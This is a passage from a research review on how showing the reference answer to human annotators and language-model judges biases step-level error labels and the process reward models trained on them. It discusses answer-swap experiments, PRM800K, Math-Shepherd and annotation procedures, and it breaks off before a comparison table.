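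Researchers could test this with less work by using existing data. They could take steps that PRM800K's annotators labelled negative, mix them with steps the annotators accepted, and show them all to experts with only the problem and the earlier steps. If the experts judged many of the rejected steps valid, that would show that the labels were too harsh, although it wouldn't prove that seeing the answer was the reason.

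## What happens when the steps stay the same and only the answer shown to the judge changes?

A language model judging the same steps often changes its verdict when researchers change only the answer they show it. A false answer that matches the solution's conclusion makes the judge miss errors, and one that contradicts the conclusion makes it report errors in correct steps. It is unclear whether people react the same way. Searches of the machine learning literature found no experiment that randomly assigned human step annotators to see the answer or not, though psychology or education journals may contain one.

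### Human annotators without a comparison group

Two more projects gave all their human annotators the same information. *GRACE* (2023) studies a method that uses a second model to guide the choice of reasoning steps. Its annotators saw the reference solution and looked for the first major mistake, using the same definition as DeepMind's annotators. Two people labelled 100 solutions and agreed so closely (a kappa of 0.93) that the researchers had only one of them label all 400. Since both had the reference solution, their agreement can't show how much it influenced them.

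The three science and engineering undergraduates who annotated solutions for *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) saw the final answer along with the question and the chain of thought. The interface also pre-filled best guesses, such as the expected position of the error. These guesses probably steer an annotator more than the answer does, but again there was no group without them.

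### Building the physics labels

The most direct evidence comes from the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, which used language models as judges. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 237 solutions. The researchers chose questions that needed several steps of physical reasoning and had one exact answer, to make lucky guesses unlikely. They planted no errors, so the errors were realistic, but someone had to find them.

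Physicists and AI models looked for them separately. The physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing them. The lead author then combined the two groups' labels and settled disagreements without seeing which group had proposed which label.

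The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions both had labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The labels are therefore more reliable for results that depend on the final answer than for results about where the error was.

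Eight other models then judged the solutions, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. Each had to report whether a solution contained an error and, if so, which step was the first false one. The three main conditions differed in what the judge knew about the answer:

- Answer-blind judges saw only the problem and the complete solution.
- Judges with an unverified answer also saw the reference answer, as a proposal that might be wrong.
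- Judges with a certified answer saw the same answer described as known to be correct. The prompt warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

The researchers also tried revealing the answer after the judges gave a first verdict and showing the solution one step at a time. When they had corrected a faulty answer key, they showed the judges the corrected answer.

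### Where the improvement came from

Yeadon and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of flawed solutions flagged + share of sound solutions passed) / 2

A judge that flags every solution, or none, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results show why this is a better measure than recall alone. When it wasn't shown the answer, it caught 97% of the flawed solutions, more than any other judge, but passed only 8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

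Averaged over the eight judges, balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.712 with an unverified answer and 0.796 with a certified one. The judges caught more of the flawed solutions and passed more of the sound ones, which looks like better checking.

But a program that only compared final answers with the key would have scored 0.888 on these solutions. Without the answer, the best judge, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844. Much of the judges' improvement could therefore have come from comparing final answers too.

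The separate results for the three kinds of solution support this explanation. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| | Answer-blind | Certified answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer solutions flagged | 65% | 95% | +0.299 |
| Flawed right-answer solutions flagged | 52% | 44% | −0.083 |
| Sound solutions passed | 66% | 76% | +0.102 |

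Showing the answer raised recall by 30 percentage points where it could reveal the error, and didn't raise it where it couldn't. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance without the answer (0.528), but with a certified answer it caught 96% of the wrong-answer solutions, close to Claude Fable 5's 99%. A weak judge could easily have done this by comparing the solution's answer with the certified one, and it is hard to see how it could have learned to check difficult physics from a single number.

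The fall on flawed right-answer solutions is much less certain. There were only 24 such solutions, and the 95% interval runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the true effect could be anything from a large fall to a small rise. The interval does rule out an improvement close in size to the one on wrong-answer solutions. Six judges got worse, one got better and one stayed the same.

Among the 154 solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. On average, the judges became more willing to pass a solution whose answer matched the key, but their ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones hardly changed. Most of the belief-bias experiments on people show the same pattern. An unbiased judge should also flag somewhat fewer solutions, as the calculation from these counts showed.

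This result has limited practical importance because only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was for a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. Average recall on these two solutions fell from 88% to 56% when the judges had the certified answer. A project would most want to catch this kind of error, but two solutions are far too few to support a conclusion.

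The labels may also be least reliable here, because the researchers could see the reference answer while labeling. If they missed a subtle error in a solution with a correct answer, a judge that correctly flagged it would lose a point. If judges object less when they know the answer is right, such missed errors would make knowing the answer look more helpful than it is.

### Swapping the answer

Flawed solutions with right answers may contain different kinds of errors from solutions with wrong answers, so the comparison above can't isolate the effect of the answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept each solution the same and changed only the certified answer.

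For example, the judge could see the solution to 16/64 that works out 64 ÷ 8 as 6 and ends with 1/3. In one version, the judge is told that 1/4 is known to be correct, which contradicts the solution, and in the other that 1/3 is. The division error is the same in both versions.

The researchers ran this test on 82 of the 83 wrong-answer physics solutions with seven of the judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because they couldn't fix its settings to give stable verdicts. They chose the solutions and the main comparisons before running the judges. Telling the judges that a solution's own wrong answer was correct, instead of showing them the true one, reduced the share of solutions they flagged by 0.659 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711). That share was also 0.389 lower than when the judges saw no answer. Losing a helpful clue therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, because the false answer made the judges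 miss errors that they caught without any answer.

In 177 cases, an answer-blind judge had correctly identified the first wrong step. When the same judge saw the true answer certified as correct, it passed 2 of these solutions. When it saw each solution's own wrong answer certified instead, it passed 98. Some of the 177 may have been lucky guesses, but luck can't explain the difference between 2 and 98, since the cases are the same. The researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the main results.

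They also ran the test in reverse on 50 sound solutions. For each one, they took a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question and told the judges it was known to be correct. This raised the share of flagged solutions by 0.580 (0.451 to 0.699). The table shows the changes in this share for each judge.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, answer-blind | Flawed: own wrong answer certified, compared with true answer | Flawed: own wrong answer certified, compared with answer-blind | Sound: false answer certified, compared with true answer |
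|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.525 | −0.195 | −0.183 | +0.208 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −0.561 | −0.232 | +0.458 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.540 | −0.744 | −0.244 | +0.720 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.595 | −0.815 | −0.585 | +0.660 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −0.793 | −0.268 | +0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −0.720 | −0.573 | +0.633 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.844 | −0.787 | −0.641 | +0.658 |

Even the judges that were good at finding errors were swayed by the answer they were shown. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without the answer and 19% when it was told that their wrong answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 84% to 27%. Both fell below the rate at which every other judge flagged these solutions without the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed least because it kept flagging almost everything. The lead author had accidentally consulted Claude Fable 5 on about three disputed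 labels, but leaving that model out of the analysis barely changes the average effects.

A judge that accepts a false answer has good reason to conclude that a solution contradicting it contains an error, which partly explains the extra flags on sound solutions. The judges could have limited the damage by flagging only the last line, but 82.9% of the new flags (165 of 199) were on an earlier step. So once the judges suspected the conclusion, they usually claimed to have found a fault in reasoning they had previously accepted. The percentage doesn't show that they favoured earlier steps, since a judge picking one of ten steps at random would choose one before the last line 90% of the time.

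Some of those faults could be real ones that the physicists and models missed. But that probably doesn't explain most of the new flags, because the same judges had passed the same solutions when they had the true answer.

Showing the judge a false matching answer has a much larger effect (−0.389 compared with answer-blind judging) than showing a true one for flawed right-answer solutions (−0.083). One likely reason is that an answer-blind judge can sometimes work out that a wrong-answer solution's answer is wrong, and the false answer removes that clue. There is no such clue in a flawed right-answer solution, and a strong judge may already have worked out that its answer is right. The smaller figure is the better guide for projects with reliable answer keys, but it is less certain.

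The larger figure applies when a model's answer contains the same mistake as the reference answer. That can happen without anyone swapping the answers, since Yeadon and colleagues found fault with 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed.

### Where the judges placed the error

When the models were wrong, they mostly accepted the step that contained the real error. People who know that an attempt failed might instead blame a sound step before it. The table shows where the models placed the first error in the 107 flawed solutions.

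| Judge's verdict | Answer-blind | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named the true first error | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Named an earlier step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Found no error, or named no step | 38.3% | 16.5% |

When shown the true answer, the judges missed far fewer flawed solutions, but they more often flagged a step after the first error. These late flags rose by about 14 percentage points, slightly more than correct flags, which rose by about 12. A late flag is a wrong first-error label because it treats at least one false step as correct.

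Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the judges may have worked backwards from the final answer, though their experiment can't confirm this. A judge that starts from a wrong answer would reach the later consequences of an error before its source. In the greatest common factor problem from PRM800K, for example, the judge would see the wrong factorisation in the last few lines before reaching the third step, where the error first appeared.

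On the 19 flawed solutions where the physicists, the models and the final labels all agreed on the first error, showing judges the true answer raised the share of errors they located exactly from 38% to 63%. Disputed labels therefore don't explain the improvement, though these were probably the clearest errors. A true answer helps models find the error, but much less than it helps them notice that one exists.

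*LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) tested whether models could name the first mistaken step in a student's solution, with and without a full worked solution for comparison. As the title says, models failed even with the worked solution, which might be expected to help more than a final answer because it shows where the two solutions diverge. The researchers also had a model correct the student's solution first and used that correction as the reference. They expected a correction in the student's own style to be easier to compare than a textbook solution that takes a different route.

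### Marking against a false solution

The same research group had already seen models defer to a false reference when marking physics answers. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, used 1,151 questions from British school examinations and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had answered them in an earlier study, and three people marked its answers. Five newer models then marked the same answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one.

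DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the false solutions by altering the correct answer in one of five simple ways, such as reversing its sign or multiplying it by ten. The researchers measured error as the difference between a model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. When they averaged the five models' marks, the mean error was 12.7% without a solution, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with the false one. On the 652 questions where the human markers had given full marks, the individual models' errors with a false solution ranged from about 29% to 60%. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks.

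The false solution made the models much too harsh, but they could still usually tell the better answers from the worse ones. The rank correlation between their average marks and the human marks, which would be 1 if both put the answers in the same order, fell from 0.849 without a solution to 0.772 with a false one.

This experiment is weaker evidence of bias than the swap test, because the instructions changed along with the reference. Models given a solution were instructed to compare the student's answer with it and to mark strictly. They were also instructed to give credit for a clearly correct alternative method, but a model that rejected a right answer for not matching a false solution was partly following instructions. Most questions were also worth only one or two marks, so the models were often marking a final answer rather than a chain of steps.

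Showing the five models a correct solution reduced the number of wrong answers that all of them gave full marks from 13 to 2, but it increased the number of right answers that all of them gave zero from 9 to 12. These numbers are too small to be more than suggestive. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues think the solution may have given the models a stricter template, so that they rejected valid answers expressed in a different form. OpenAI withheld reference solutions from PRM800K's annotators out of a similar concern.

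### Solving a problem is easier than checking it

The most capable models can nearly always work out the answers to school mathematics problems themselves, so withholding the answer doesn't keep it from them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether this interferes with their judgement of the steps. They took problems with correct solutions and created 1,001 pairs of a problem and a solution in which the final answer was still right but the reasoning was flawed. The flaws were of four kinds:

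- The problem lacked a fact that the solution relied on.
- The steps were in a random order.
- An essential step was missing.
- The argument was circular, and simply asserted the answer in impressive language.

Nine models graded these solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws and any lower grade counted as catching the flaw. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They caught far fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%.

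In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without mentioning the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap, inferred that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally", and gave full marks. A person who already knew that the answer was 25 might make the same assumption.

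Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the definition of an error. Under the strict rule in the physics study, an omitted derivation alone is not an error, and a shuffled solution can consist entirely of true statements. Sun, Yeo and colleagues did show the models examples in which shuffled steps and invented premises received low grades. Still, the wrong-answer solutions contained ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or the wrong formula, which may have been easier to spot than a missing line. The researchers ruled out differences in writing style as the explanation, but not differences in the type of flaw.

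In another experiment, the researchers addressed this problem by keeping the reasoning the same. They took solutions with flawed reasoning but right answers, which four open models had wrongly passed, and added 1 to the final answer. This alone changed the verdict to "incorrect" in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing only the model's internal representation of the answer, a technique called causal patching, had a similar effect.

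This shows that the original verdicts depended on the right answer. But the models may have rejected the altered solutions only because of the new error in the last line, so the result doesn't show that they would have detected the flawed reasoning if they hadn't seen the right answer. In one published example, the model rejects the altered solution because a coefficient is 22 instead of 21, but still doesn't flag the circular argument before it. The physics experiment avoids this problem because it never altered the solutions.

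### How much of this applies to people?

Sun, Yeo and colleagues also recruited 195 people in the United States online and gave them the same grading scale and examples. Each person solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. When grading, they caught the flaw in 80.3% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers, and gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions.

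The gap between right and wrong answers was therefore about 6 percentage points for people, compared with more than 45 for GPT-5. People got only the easier problems, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The study also didn't vary whether graders were given the reference answer, so although they could work it out themselves, we can't tell how being told it would have affected their grading. The types of flaw differed between the two groups of solutions, as they did for the models, and people did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step.

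People and models may reach similar verdicts in different ways. The human participants spent less time grading solutions than solving problems. The models wrote more when grading flawed solutions with correct answers than when solving problems, and they often solved the problem first and then checked whether the answers matched. Instructions to slow down might therefore help annotators who skim the steps after seeing the answer more than they help models, which can write at length and still endorse a bad argument.

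The effects in the physics study are unlikely to be the same size for human annotators. The models were told that a false answer was known to be correct, and most of them accepted this even when they could find the real error themselves. A physicist who had found a clear error might question the answer key instead. But an annotator who is paid by the hour, can't contact the researchers and is unsure about an Olympiad problem might well defer to it. On problems that people can't solve, the answer could even influence them more than it influences models, because a strong model might have worked it out already.

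The models' overall accuracy probably improved because they could compare a solution's answer with the key, and people can do that just as easily. Researchers could run the swap test on people with very few changes, although they would have to mislead some annotators about the answer and tell them afterwards.

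## What does a reward model learn from labels made with the answer in view?

A reward model learns to predict the labels, including any influence the answer had on them. When the outcome alone decides the labels, the model can miss nearly all solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A model trained on PRM800K, whose annotators saw the answer but were told to judge the steps, catches about a third of them. None of the studies described here trains the same model on human labels made with and without the answer in view, so we don't know whether hiding the answer would have produced a better model.

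### From labels to scores

Training a PRM means adjusting it until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. If y is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for one labelled incorrect, and r is the PRM's score for the step, the usual loss is:

loss = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

Over many similar steps, the average loss is lowest when r equals the share that annotators labelled as correct. If they label 65% of a certain kind of step as correct, the PRM learns to score such steps at about 0.65, whether or not the steps are valid.

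A PRM scores each step from the problem and the solution so far. The annotator may have known how the solution ended, but the PRM doesn't get that information, so it learns how solutions containing such a step usually end. The invented labels below illustrate this. In 100 solutions, the solver checks a few cases and assumes the pattern always holds, which is invalid but usually gives the right answer. In another 100, the solver lists every case by hand, which is valid but often leads to a miscount later.

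| Invented numbers, out of 100 solutions each | Assumes the pattern holds (invalid) | Lists the cases (valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution ends with the right answer | 80 | 30 |
| Step labelled correct by answer-blind annotators | 20 | 90 |
| Step labelled correct by annotators influenced by the answer | 65 | 58 |
| Step labelled correct if the label just copies the outcome | 80 | 30 |

A PRM trained on the answer-blind labels scores the valid step at 0.90 and the invalid step at 0.20. One trained on the influenced labels scores the invalid step slightly higher than the valid one. Even so, the influenced annotators in this example sometimes labeled against the outcome, rejecting 16 of the 80 invalid steps that led to a right answer and accepting 28 of the 70 valid steps that led to a wrong one. If a developer used the PRM trained on their labels as a reward, the next model would learn to assume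 patterns more often.

### Careless labels and biased labels

Suppose instead that annotators are careless and give the wrong label 20% of the time, regardless of the final answer. The PRM would learn to score the invalid step at 0.20 and the valid one at 0.80. These scores are less extreme than they should be, but the valid step still scores higher, and more labels would make the scores more precise.

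More labels don't fix mistakes that depend on the answer. For an invalid step, the PRM learns:

score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of solutions with this step that end correctly, a is how often annotators pass the step when the answer is right, and b is how often they pass it when the answer is wrong. For the invalid step in the table, this gives a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65. If annotators ignored the answer, a and b would be equal and q would not affect the score. When a is larger than b, the score rises with q, so the PRM is partly predicting whether the final answer is right, and more data makes that prediction more precise.

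### Labels or selection?

Choosing which solutions to label can also distort a PRM, even if every label is accurate. Suppose 100 solutions each include a long multiplication, which is wrong in five of them. All five end with a wrong answer, and so do 20 others because of unrelated mistakes. If a developer collects labels only on these 25 solutions, the multiplication will be wrong in a fifth of the labeled set. A PRM that can't check the multiplication itself will then learn to score such steps 0.80 instead of 0.95, as it might if annotators had labeled too harshly.

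OpenAI deliberately chose mostly wrong-answer solutions for the second phase of PRM800K. Annotators in that phase saw few right-answer solutions that they might label too leniently, so any bias in their labels is more likely to be harsh. The PRM was also trained on few examples of invalid steps that led to right answers, so it could be poor at catching them even if the annotators were not. Hiding the answer from annotators would not have changed either effect of this selection. To separate the effect of showing the answer from the effect of selection, researchers have to label the same solutions both with the answer shown and with it hidden.

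### When the outcome defines the label

Some labels depend on the answer by design. To avoid the cost of human annotation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as good if at least one continuation reached the reference answer.

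Under this definition, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 counts as a good step because it gives the correct answer, 1/4. An incorrect step also gets a good label if the completer later corrects the error. A valid first step gets a bad label if the completer can't solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations, their method matched 86% of these labels. Using more continuations lowered the accuracy, which they attributed to false positives. This is plausible, since each continuation is another chance to reach the answer by luck. If a continuation from an incorrect step has a 10% chance of ending correctly, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with four continuations and 57% with eight. The labels also matched the human ones less well when the completer had not been trained on the same questions. The same step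 could therefore get a different label depending on the completer's training.

A PRM trained on these labels was better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among candidate solutions to MATH problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times the size, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than the kind of open model they were testing. They acknowledge that the effect of noise in their labels is still unknown. Their test also checked only the final answer of the chosen solution, so a PRM could do well by predicting whether the final answer was right, even if it had learned little about the steps.

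### Outcome labels against human and model judgement

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen (2025) tested both abilities in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on labels from continuations, from a judging model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and from PRM800K's annotators. Each PRM then chose the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and looked for first errors in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of sound solutions it passes, so it is low if either share is low.

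| Source of the labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, data from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The judging model's labels produced a PRM that was better at finding errors and slightly worse at choosing right answers. PRM800K produced the PRM that was best at finding errors, with the least data, but its solutions were different too, so its labels may not fully explain the result. The four PRMs were almost equally good at choosing right answers, and none beat a majority vote among the eight solutions (66.2%).

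Qwen's continuation labels worked well on easy problems. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, the PRM trained on them scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for training on PRM800K and 60.9 for training on the judging model's labels. On the hardest set, it passed only 54.4% of the sound solutions. This is likely because the completer often failed on hard problems even after a valid step, so the labels trained the PRM to reject valid steps.

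The most relevant test is the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite an error in their reasoning. A PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' data correctly identified the error in about 19 of them, and the same base model trained on PRM800K did so in about 174. PRM800K's annotators knew the reference answer, so seeing it clearly didn't reduce their labels to a record of whether the final answer was right. But the PRM800K model still failed on about two thirds of the solutions, and this result doesn't show whether the cause was lenient labels, the shortage of such solutions in the training data, or the limits of a small model.

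Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of turning step scores into one score for the whole solution. For PRMs trained on continuation labels, using only the last step's score worked best, as one would expect if the scores are forecasts that improve as the solution goes on. For PRMs trained on human or judging-model labels, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better. This is expected if each score reflects the validity of its own step, and it is further evidence that PRM800K's labels are mostly about the steps.

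Four publicly available PRMs, including the one released by Wang and colleagues, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had shifted towards judging the answer. They attribute the shift to tuning PRMs to pick right answers, so biased labels aren't the only possible cause.

ProcessBench has a weakness as a test of answer-aware labels, because its annotators also had the reference answers and solutions. If they and PRM800K's annotators missed the same kinds of flaw, a PRM that had learned to miss those flaws would lose no points.

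The Qwen team eventually kept a training example only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a PRM trained on the remaining 40% found errors about as well as one trained on the judging model's labels for the full set. A 7-billion-parameter PRM the team trained with this filter found about 290 of the 521 errors. The filter probably discards many solutions that reach the right answer despite an error, since labels based on continuations tend to miss errors that don't affect the answer. The PRM must have learned to catch such errors largely from other examples.

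### Model labellers that receive the answer

Other projects have a language model label the steps with a reference in view. In *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labels each step as positive or negative. Its prompt includes a reference, described as both the "correct solution" and the "correct answer", to use as ground truth. Under the prompt's rule, a step is negative only if it is clearly incorrect and also prevents the solution from progressing. A model that followed this rule exactly would label the cancelled sixes positive, because they lead to the answer. The rule requires the same leniency that outcome bias might produce in a human annotator.

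Lin and colleagues trained the model that writes the solutions on both these labels and whether the final answer was right, and compared it with a model trained only on whether the final answer was right. Before training, another model, judging without seeing the answer, found errors in 27.3% of the solutions that reached the right answer on a set of 500 problems. After three rounds, it found errors in 21.1% with outcome training alone and 19.9% with the step labels added. Each percentage is based on roughly 300 solutions, so the 1.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The lenient rule may be why the labels added so little, but Lin and colleagues didn't try a stricter one or a labeller that couldn't see the reference.

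The judge also counted trivial slips as errors. In one published example, the solution lists 121 among the perfect squares up to 120 and then removes it within the same step. The judge marked that step as the first error.

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) makes fuller use of the reference solution. Its labelling model matches each step to one or more steps of the reference, to a sentence in the problem, or to another step in the same solution. It then explains whether the step is correct and labels it. A step can also match nothing, which should help keep valid methods that the reference doesn't use from being marked wrong. When the resulting PRM chose among 20 solutions, it did only slightly better than an ORM (80.0% against 79.7% on grade-school problems, and 20.9% against 20.2% on MATH problems). As in the other tests of this kind, choosing solutions with right answers is weak evidence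 of what the PRM learned about the steps.

The method also depends on correct references. Rizvi and colleagues expect a mistake in a reference to affect only the steps that match it, but they tested only references without mistakes. The physics judges given a false answer often reported errors throughout a sound solution, so their expectation needs testing.

Human labels can also influence datasets that models produce later. According to Rizvi and colleagues, the ThinkPRM and R-PRM projects had models write explanations of whether steps were correct and kept only those that agreed with PRM800K's labels. If PRM800K's annotators were too harsh on some kind of valid step, this filter would favour explanations that made the same mistake.

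### A model that learned about steps from answers alone

A DeepMind result suggests that a reward model can learn more about steps from outcome labels than this account implies. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on whether each solution's final answer was right, then had it make a prediction after every step. On 162 solutions with 913 steps, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer and checking it.

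If so, the ORM learned something about sound reasoning from training on outcomes. Alternatively, the step labels may have partly reflected outcomes, because the annotators had the worked solution and could reject a step that the solver would have to undo. That judgment is close to what an ORM estimates, which is the chance of still getting the right answer.

The overall figures can't settle this, because an ORM could produce the same pattern without checking any reasoning. In a ten-step solution with its first error in step 7 and a wrong answer, the outcome label is "incorrect" for all ten steps, while the step labels are "correct" for the first six and "incorrect" for the last four. An ORM that rates every step correct until an implausible answer appears in step 10 would agree with seven of the step labels and only one of the outcome labels.

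The last step provides a better test because the two kinds of label differ there only when the answer is right but the annotators found a mistake in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues report that the ORM's predictions still matched the step labels more closely, so it must have rejected some solutions with right answers. If annotators had overlooked flaws because the answer was right, the two sets of labels would have been more alike, and the difference in how well the ORM matched them would have been smaller. Outcome bias therefore can't explain this result, though with 162 solutions it probably depends on a small number of cases.

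Two other findings support this. Among submitted solutions with right answers, annotators found fewer flawed ones when the ORM chose the submission than when a majority vote did. In models that learned from reward without imitating worked solutions, rewarding the ORM's score instead of the right answer reduced the share of right-answer solutions with flaws from 12.4% to 5.5%. These percentages cover only solutions with right answers, so the ORM can't have caused the drop just by picking out right answers. It may have favoured fluent solutions whose flaws are harder to see, but it seems more likely that it learned to judge the reasoning to some extent.

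Uesato and colleagues warn that this transfer may be specific to mathematics, where incorrect steps seldom lead to the right answer. That pattern holds for the grade-school problems they used, and Qwen's continuation labels also worked best on such problems. But in ProcessBench's hardest set, annotators found an error in about half of the solutions with right answers. The PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' outcome-based labels correctly identified the error in about three of those 259 flawed solutions.

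## How can annotation be arranged so that the answer helps without steering the labels?

The most promising arrangement is to have annotators label the steps without the reference answer, save those labels, and only then show them the answer and have them label again. Each step then has one label that the answer couldn't have influenced and another made with its help. Forensic laboratories use a similar procedure, and language models acting as judges were best at locating errors when they worked this way. But the models also withdrew some correct objections once they saw the answer, and none of the studies described here tried the procedure on human step annotators.

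### Hiding the answer

The simplest remedy is to remove the reference answer and reference solution from the annotators' screen. The project can still use the answer key, because software can compare final answers without showing annotators the result. If an annotator finds no error in a solution with a wrong answer, the project can send it to a second annotator, mixed in with other work so that the assignment doesn't reveal that the answer is wrong. ProcessBench discarded such solutions instead. In the physics study, models that weren't shown the answer found no error in about 35% of the wrong-answer solutions on average. At that rate, an annotator would send about 29 solutions from a batch of 237 to a second reading.

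Withholding the answer mainly makes hard problems more difficult to label. ProcessBench's experts hesitated without a reference, and an annotator who can't solve a problem may reject a valid but unfamiliar step. A project could let annotators request the answer when they are stuck and record that they did. Most labels would still be made without the answer, and users of the data could exclude the others or check whether they differ.

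Annotators who aren't shown the answer key can still see the solution's own final answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, by Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), proposes masking that too. Annotators would first read the reasoning without the final answer, then uncover the answer and judge whether it follows from the reasoning. The stated purpose is to reduce hindsight bias. Shukla and colleagues plan to have two annotators label each of 2,400 solutions, with a third settling disagreements, but they report no results.

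Masking works only if the lines above don't reveal the answer. In the cyclist problem, covering "25 km/h" achieves little if "120 ÷ 5 = 25" is still visible. Covering the whole last step would hide the number but also the only error, so annotators would have to judge that step after uncovering it.

### Showing the answer with a warning

A project can also keep the answer on screen and warn annotators that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but the available evidence gives little reason to rely on it.

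Yeadon and colleagues included such a warning when they gave their judging models the certified answer, but recall on flawed solutions with right answers still didn't rise. With an unverified answer, they used a stronger warning, telling the models not to assume the answer was correct and not to treat agreement with it as evidence of sound reasoning. Recall on these solutions was then about 49%, between the rates without an answer and with a certified one, but these differences could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test the same prompts without the warnings, so the warnings may have prevented a larger fall.

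Experiments on people had similar results. Telling Fischhoff's students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome didn't remove hindsight bias, though replications have had mixed results. Stressing logic didn't remove belief bias in the students tested by Evans and colleagues. But asking people to set aside what they know isn't quite the same as warning them about hindsight bias and explaining how it works, so these results don't settle whether a good warning, with examples and practice, would help annotators.

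### Showing the answer after a first verdict

Yeadon and colleagues tested this order on their eight judging models. Each model first judged a solution without seeing the certified reference answer. The researchers then showed the model its own verdict and the reference answer, and let it keep or change the verdict.

Among flawed solutions the models had first passed, they flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers after seeing the answer, but only 18.0% of those with right answers. The answer therefore prompted corrections mainly when it exposed an error. Both percentages are averages over the models, and some models' figures are based on very few solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had first passed only one solution of each kind because it flagged nearly everything.

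Models often change a verdict because someone asks them to look again. As a control, the researchers replayed the first verdict and asked the model to reconsider without revealing the answer. The 93.8% and 18.0% are raw rates, so they include any changes a second look alone would have caused.

The researchers did subtract the control when they counted withdrawn flags. Revealing the answer raised the share of flags that models withdrew by 41 percentage points on sound solutions, where withdrawing was correct, and by 19 points on flawed solutions with right answers, where it was a mistake. Suppose a judge with these average rates reads all 237 physics solutions. It would at first flag about 45 of the 130 sound solutions and 12 of the 24 flawed ones with right answers. After seeing the answers, it would withdraw about 19 of the mistaken flags and two of the correct ones.

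Stronger models tended to be better at withdrawing false alarms while keeping correct objections. Among those with enough cases to compare, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at this. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B withdrew flags about equally often whether or not the solution contained an error. If people behave similarly, showing the answer late is safer with annotators who can check the steps themselves.

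The table compares this order with the other conditions. The 65% and the percentages for flawed right-answer solutions are approximations calculated from published averages.

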